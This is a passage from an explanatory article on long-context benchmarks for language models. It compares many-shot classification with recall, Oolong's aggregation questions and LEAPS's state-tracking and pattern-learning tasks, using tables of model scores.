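Two unrelated rankings of 22 models would typically have a correlation about 0.2 away from zero, so none of these values is clearly different from zero. Someone who chose a model for document questions by its many-shot classification score would therefore have done about as well by choosing at random. Some other categories are correlated, such as answering questions from retrieved passages and answering questions about long documents, which have a correlation of 0.86 among the same models.

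A model can do well on classification and poorly on recall, or the reverse. At 128,000 tokens, Ministral-8B was 84.4% accurate on classification but scored only 12.8% on recall, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.1% on classification and 91.2% on recall.

A model can miss most of a long prompt and still classify well, because the prompt contains many examples of each label. A 128,000-token Banking-77 prompt holds about 60 examples of each intent, whereas a recall task has a single right item. If a model could use any given example only 12.8% of the time, it would still have about eight usable examples of the right intent. That may be nearly enough, since Llama2-80k's accuracy levelled off at about ten per label on this dataset. This could reconcile Ministral's scores with Zou and colleagues' view that classification is mainly retrieval.

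Low correlations can also have less interesting causes. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer questions directly, and heavy instruction tuning may harm many-shot classification. Classification would still be a poor substitute for the other tests if either were the cause. Yen and colleagues recommend testing models on several kinds of task, and using questions with retrieved passages for quick checks during development.

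### Oolong: adding up many small judgements

Newer benchmarks are designed to stop models from relying on a few useful examples. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about how information is distributed in a long input. A model has to find the relevant sections, categorize each one and combine the results. For example, given a thousand bank queries, it might be asked which of two intents is more common.

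No single query contains the answer, so looking up the closest match doesn't help. Reading only part of the input can also fail. If 520 queries have one intent and 480 the other, a random sample of 100 would identify the more common intent only about two times in three. With a split of 900 to 100, a small sample would be enough, so the difficulty depends on how close the two counts are.

The table gives scores for five models on the synthetic half of the benchmark and on the shortest and longest inputs in the half built from real text.

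| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.3 | 64.3 | 53.5 | – | 55.0 | – |

All nine models in *Oolong*'s published table did worse at every step up in length, on both halves of the benchmark. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, lost more than 28 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens on the synthetic half. The strongest models do well on short inputs, so they clearly have the component skill, but applying it hundreds of times and keeping an accurate total gets harder as inputs grow.

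In many-shot classification, extra demonstrations give the model more information about the same question, while extra text in Oolong gives it more work to do. The same model's accuracy can therefore rise with input length in many-shot classification and fall in Oolong.

### LEAPS: following changes and learning patterns

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates these two roles of a long input. Six of its 12 datasets test state tracking, where the model has to follow a series of changes, and the other six test pattern learning, where it has to predict something from many past observations. The paper tests 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the strongest also on 512,000.

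One state-tracking task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls hidden under them. The prompt lists a series of swaps and ends with a question about where the balls on one table are. Missing a single relevant swap can make the answer wrong. The instructions forbid using code, which would make the task trivial.

Pattern learning is closer to many-shot classification. In one task, the model reads a long record of rock-paper-scissors games between two players with hidden strategies and estimates the probabilities of their next moves. In others, it predicts a chess player's move in a new position or ranks papers according to a reviewer's preferences. Each test item comes with its own set of observations, so the model can't rely on a pattern it learned in training. In principle, a longer record should improve these predictions.

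Models in earlier many-shot benchmarks learned numbered and flipped labels, which requires more than learning the output format. Yen and colleagues therefore understate what these benchmarks test when they describe them as limited to classification and format learning. Still, classification examples mostly attach labels to distinctions the model can already make.

The table gives results for the five strongest models, all released by July 2026, and for simple guessing strategies. To average over different tasks, the researchers convert each result into a z-score, (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score on a dataset, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all models and lengths. A z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean.

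| Model | State tracking, 8K tokens | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Guessing strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

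All five models got much worse at state tracking as the input grew. At 512,000 tokens, they were often no better than guessing at following cups, piles of coins or orders in a market, although most could still recall particular items almost perfectly. In an extra test on market orders, listing the events in reverse made hardly any difference to most of the models tested, which suggests they don't follow the events one by one.

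On pattern learning, sixteen times as much input brought most of these models no clear benefit. Four of the five scores fell, but so did the score for guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over guessing grew by about 0.4, while the other four leads changed by less than 0.2. With only 50 test items per dataset, changes of 0.2 or 0.3 may be noise. The models didn't necessarily fail to learn, since market movements may be almost unpredictable with any amount of data, and the longer ranking prompts also require ranking more papers.

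In one case, GPT-OSS-120B ignored most of its examples when predicting a market movement from a list of numbers. The answer matched the last number in two of the examples, so the model treated this as the rule and gave a wrong answer.

Reasoning before answering often made results worse, unlike in the tests with worked solutions. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-35B had a pattern-learning score of −1.26 with reasoning, while its base version scored −0.01. This was partly because models often used up their allowance of 16,000 extra tokens before giving an answer, though doubling the allowance brought little or no improvement.

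Three instruction-tuned models appear in both HELMET and LEAPS, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows their classification accuracy on HELMET, in percent, and their pattern-learning z-scores on LEAPS. It stops at 64,000 tokens to avoid problems at the end of the context window.

| Model | Classification, 8K tokens | Classification, 64K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 64K |
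|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 81.4 | −0.29 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6 | 81.6 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| ProLong-8B | 69.1 | 83.2 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

With eight times as much input, all three models gained at least ten points on classification but did worse on pattern learning. Llama-3.1-70B fell from well above the guessing strategies to slightly below them. These models are older and weaker than the five above, and three models are too few to establish a general rule. But they show that a model's classification accuracy can rise with prompt length while it gets worse at learning other patterns.
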